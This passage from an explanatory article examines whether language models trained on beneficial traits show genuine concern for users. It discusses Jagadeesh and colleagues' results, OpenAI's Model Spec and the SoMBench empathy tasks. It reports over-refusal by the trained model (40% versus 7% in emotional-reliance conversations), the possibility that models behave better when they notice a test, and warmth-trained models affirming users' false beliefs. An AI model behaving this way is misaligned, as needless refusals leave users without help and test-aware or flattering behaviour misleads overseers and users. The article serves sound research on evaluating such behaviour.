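The improvement depended on what the researchers rewarded. Rewarding the traits significantly improved the model's results on seven of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness and instruction following on the same conversations significantly improved none. A developer who wants caring behavior therefore can't rely on emotional or difficult conversations alone, and has to decide what counts as a good reply to them.

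The trained model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The extra refusals don't explain the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

It was also harder to corrupt. After further fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. They also think that some of their evaluations may depend on the same underlying tendencies as the traits, such as honesty, and that the method needs testing on more kinds of model and against stronger attacks.

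### Is any of the traits concern?

In their own summary of the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues list "concern for human welfare" among the traits. The full list in the paper has no trait by that name, but several come close to part of it:

- **Human-protective helpfulness** means solving a task in ways that preserve people's safety and dignity. It is the closest to concern, but it limits how the model does a task and doesn't require it to want anyone to be better off. It was not among the seven traits that the researchers scored directly.
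- **Power-asymmetry awareness** benefits people who are in a weak position relative to someone else. The woman facing a fraudster would qualify, but someone about to make a bad decision alone might not.
- **Option-preserving patience** means taking account of delayed effects and keeping future options open. A model needs this to serve someone's longer-run good, but could use it for any other long-term goal.
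- **Situational attunement** means reading the user's real state and constraints, then giving help in a form they can use. The reading is perspective-taking.

Rewarding these traits encourages much of what a concerned assistant would do, but the model may or may not have people's welfare as a goal. The behavior spread to new situations, which is some evidence that the model learned more than a set of fixed replies. Having that goal could explain the spread, but so could a general tendency to be careful and honest. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because most of the seven scored traits concern honesty, caution or fair procedure.

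### Care in developers' documents

Companies' descriptions of how their models should behave have moved from treating care as a style towards treating it as a value. OpenAI publishes its description as the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, describes the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Anthropic also builds its models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users.

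In March 2026, OpenAI limited how far its models should act on concern for people in general. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, but not one it wants models to "pursue autonomously". Models should follow the Model Spec and any applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. Otherwise, OpenAI argues, it would be training models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society.

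OpenAI then reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and under human oversight. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgment for cases that instructions don't cover.

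Care in this sense is narrower than empathic concern as Batson defines it, because the model isn't free to pursue someone's welfare however it thinks best. This limit is sensible because an assistant with strong concern and a mistaken idea of what is good for people could do a lot of damage, like a person who slips an antidepressant into a friend's drink.

Being faithful to a user's intent and caring about the user rarely conflict in ordinary cases. If the woman asks for help with the bank transfer, she wants to pay only because she thinks the debt is real, so her instruction is a poor guide to what she values. An assistant faithful to her intent would warn her, and so would one that cares about her. The two assistants might act differently if she understood the warning and still insisted on paying.

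A document of this kind states what a company wants from its models. Finding out what the models do requires tests.

### Testing the components separately

Most tests of "empathy" in language models produce a single score, a weakness Davis found in questionnaires in 1980. *ZenGen* (2026) describes SoMBench, a more detailed test of social intelligence with 3,481 questions about 284 scenarios. The questions cover 71 kinds of task, four of which come under empathy.

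| Task | What the model has to do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive-empathy inference | Work out how someone feels from their situation, role and values | Perspective-taking |
| Affective-empathy response generation | Write a reply that mirrors and validates the feeling at the right intensity | Warm expression, fitted to the person |
| Emotion-contagion modelling | Recognise how moods pass between user and system, and use steadying language where needed | Knowledge of contagion, and how to counter it |
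| Well-being-oriented altruistic motivation | Infer or produce help that comes from concern for another's welfare | Recognising concern, or acting as it would |

Scoring these tasks separately could reveal a model that writes condolences well but misjudges what people feel. The contagion task also suits an assistant, which should know that its tone affects a frightened user but should not become afraid itself.

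The fourth task combines perspective-taking with showing concern, but a model can infer that a character acted out of concern without showing any itself. SoMBench also scores every task by the model's answers to questions about written scenarios. A model could explain exactly what a caring person would do for the woman with the debt notice and then act differently when she asks it for help.

The best of 20 models answered 72% of the questions correctly. On empathy questions, the models scored an average of 5.6 points higher when the scenarios were short. The researchers also trained their own models, which after the first stage chose generic comfort when the situation called for a particular response. Wang and colleagues' models did the same when they didn't reason first. Models may learn to give generic comfort whenever sounding kind is easier than working out what someone needs.

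### Care that is costly, unobserved or unwelcome

Researchers could apply Batson's method to a language model by observing what it does when kindness puts it at a disadvantage or when nobody will know. A chat assistant's behavior when the user doesn't want the help also matters, because training on users' approval would discourage such help. Some published evaluations come close to these conditions.

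| Condition | Closest evaluation | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | *Machiavelli*, a set of text adventures in which reward and avoiding harm can conflict | The trait-trained model did better than the comparison model | It tests avoiding harm more than helping, and the victims are fictional |
| Unobserved | 16 evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues based on real use of OpenAI's models | The trait-trained model did better on 14, with an average gain of 3.6 points | The model may still expect someone to read its replies |
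| Unwelcome | Questions from sad users who state a false belief | Models trained for warmth made more errors than the originals | It tests telling people the truth, which is only part of helping them |
| Unwelcome | Conversations with users who rely on the chatbot emotionally | The trait-trained model scored 1.00, compared with 0.83 | It refused 40% of the time, compared with 7% |

The results from real use are important because a model might behave better only when it recognises that it is being tested. The gain on the real-use evaluations was 3.6 points, much smaller than the 9.1 points across all 53 evaluations. The real-use evaluations may have been harder to improve on, but the difference would also be expected if the model behaved somewhat better when it noticed a test.

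The trained model's perfect score on emotional reliance looks less impressive given the refusals. Someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot may be better off if it encourages them to see friends, but a flat refusal could resemble the behavior of the observers in Batson's experiment who left the room. But the score also rose from 0.87 to 1.00 in cases where neither model refused, so the trained model seems to have learned to do more than refuse.

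Jagadeesh and colleagues give an example that comes closer to concern. A user writes that they are stopping a benzodiazepine, a sedative, this week. They will be home alone, don't want a doctor, and ask for calm films to watch. The comparison model suggests films. The trait-trained model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose safely, and suggests films for someone already on a supervised plan. Training a model only to improve the user's mood would do little to encourage a warning about seizures. But this is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate their results.

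A stronger test would combine the three conditions. The first two already apply to the assistant that finds the debt notice while sorting the woman's post, and the third would apply if she had asked it not to bother her about money. Researchers could run this test on models trained for mood, for warmth and for beneficial traits, and record how often each one still leaves her a warning. A pleasant tone wouldn't improve the assistant's result, because she isn't there to be comforted.
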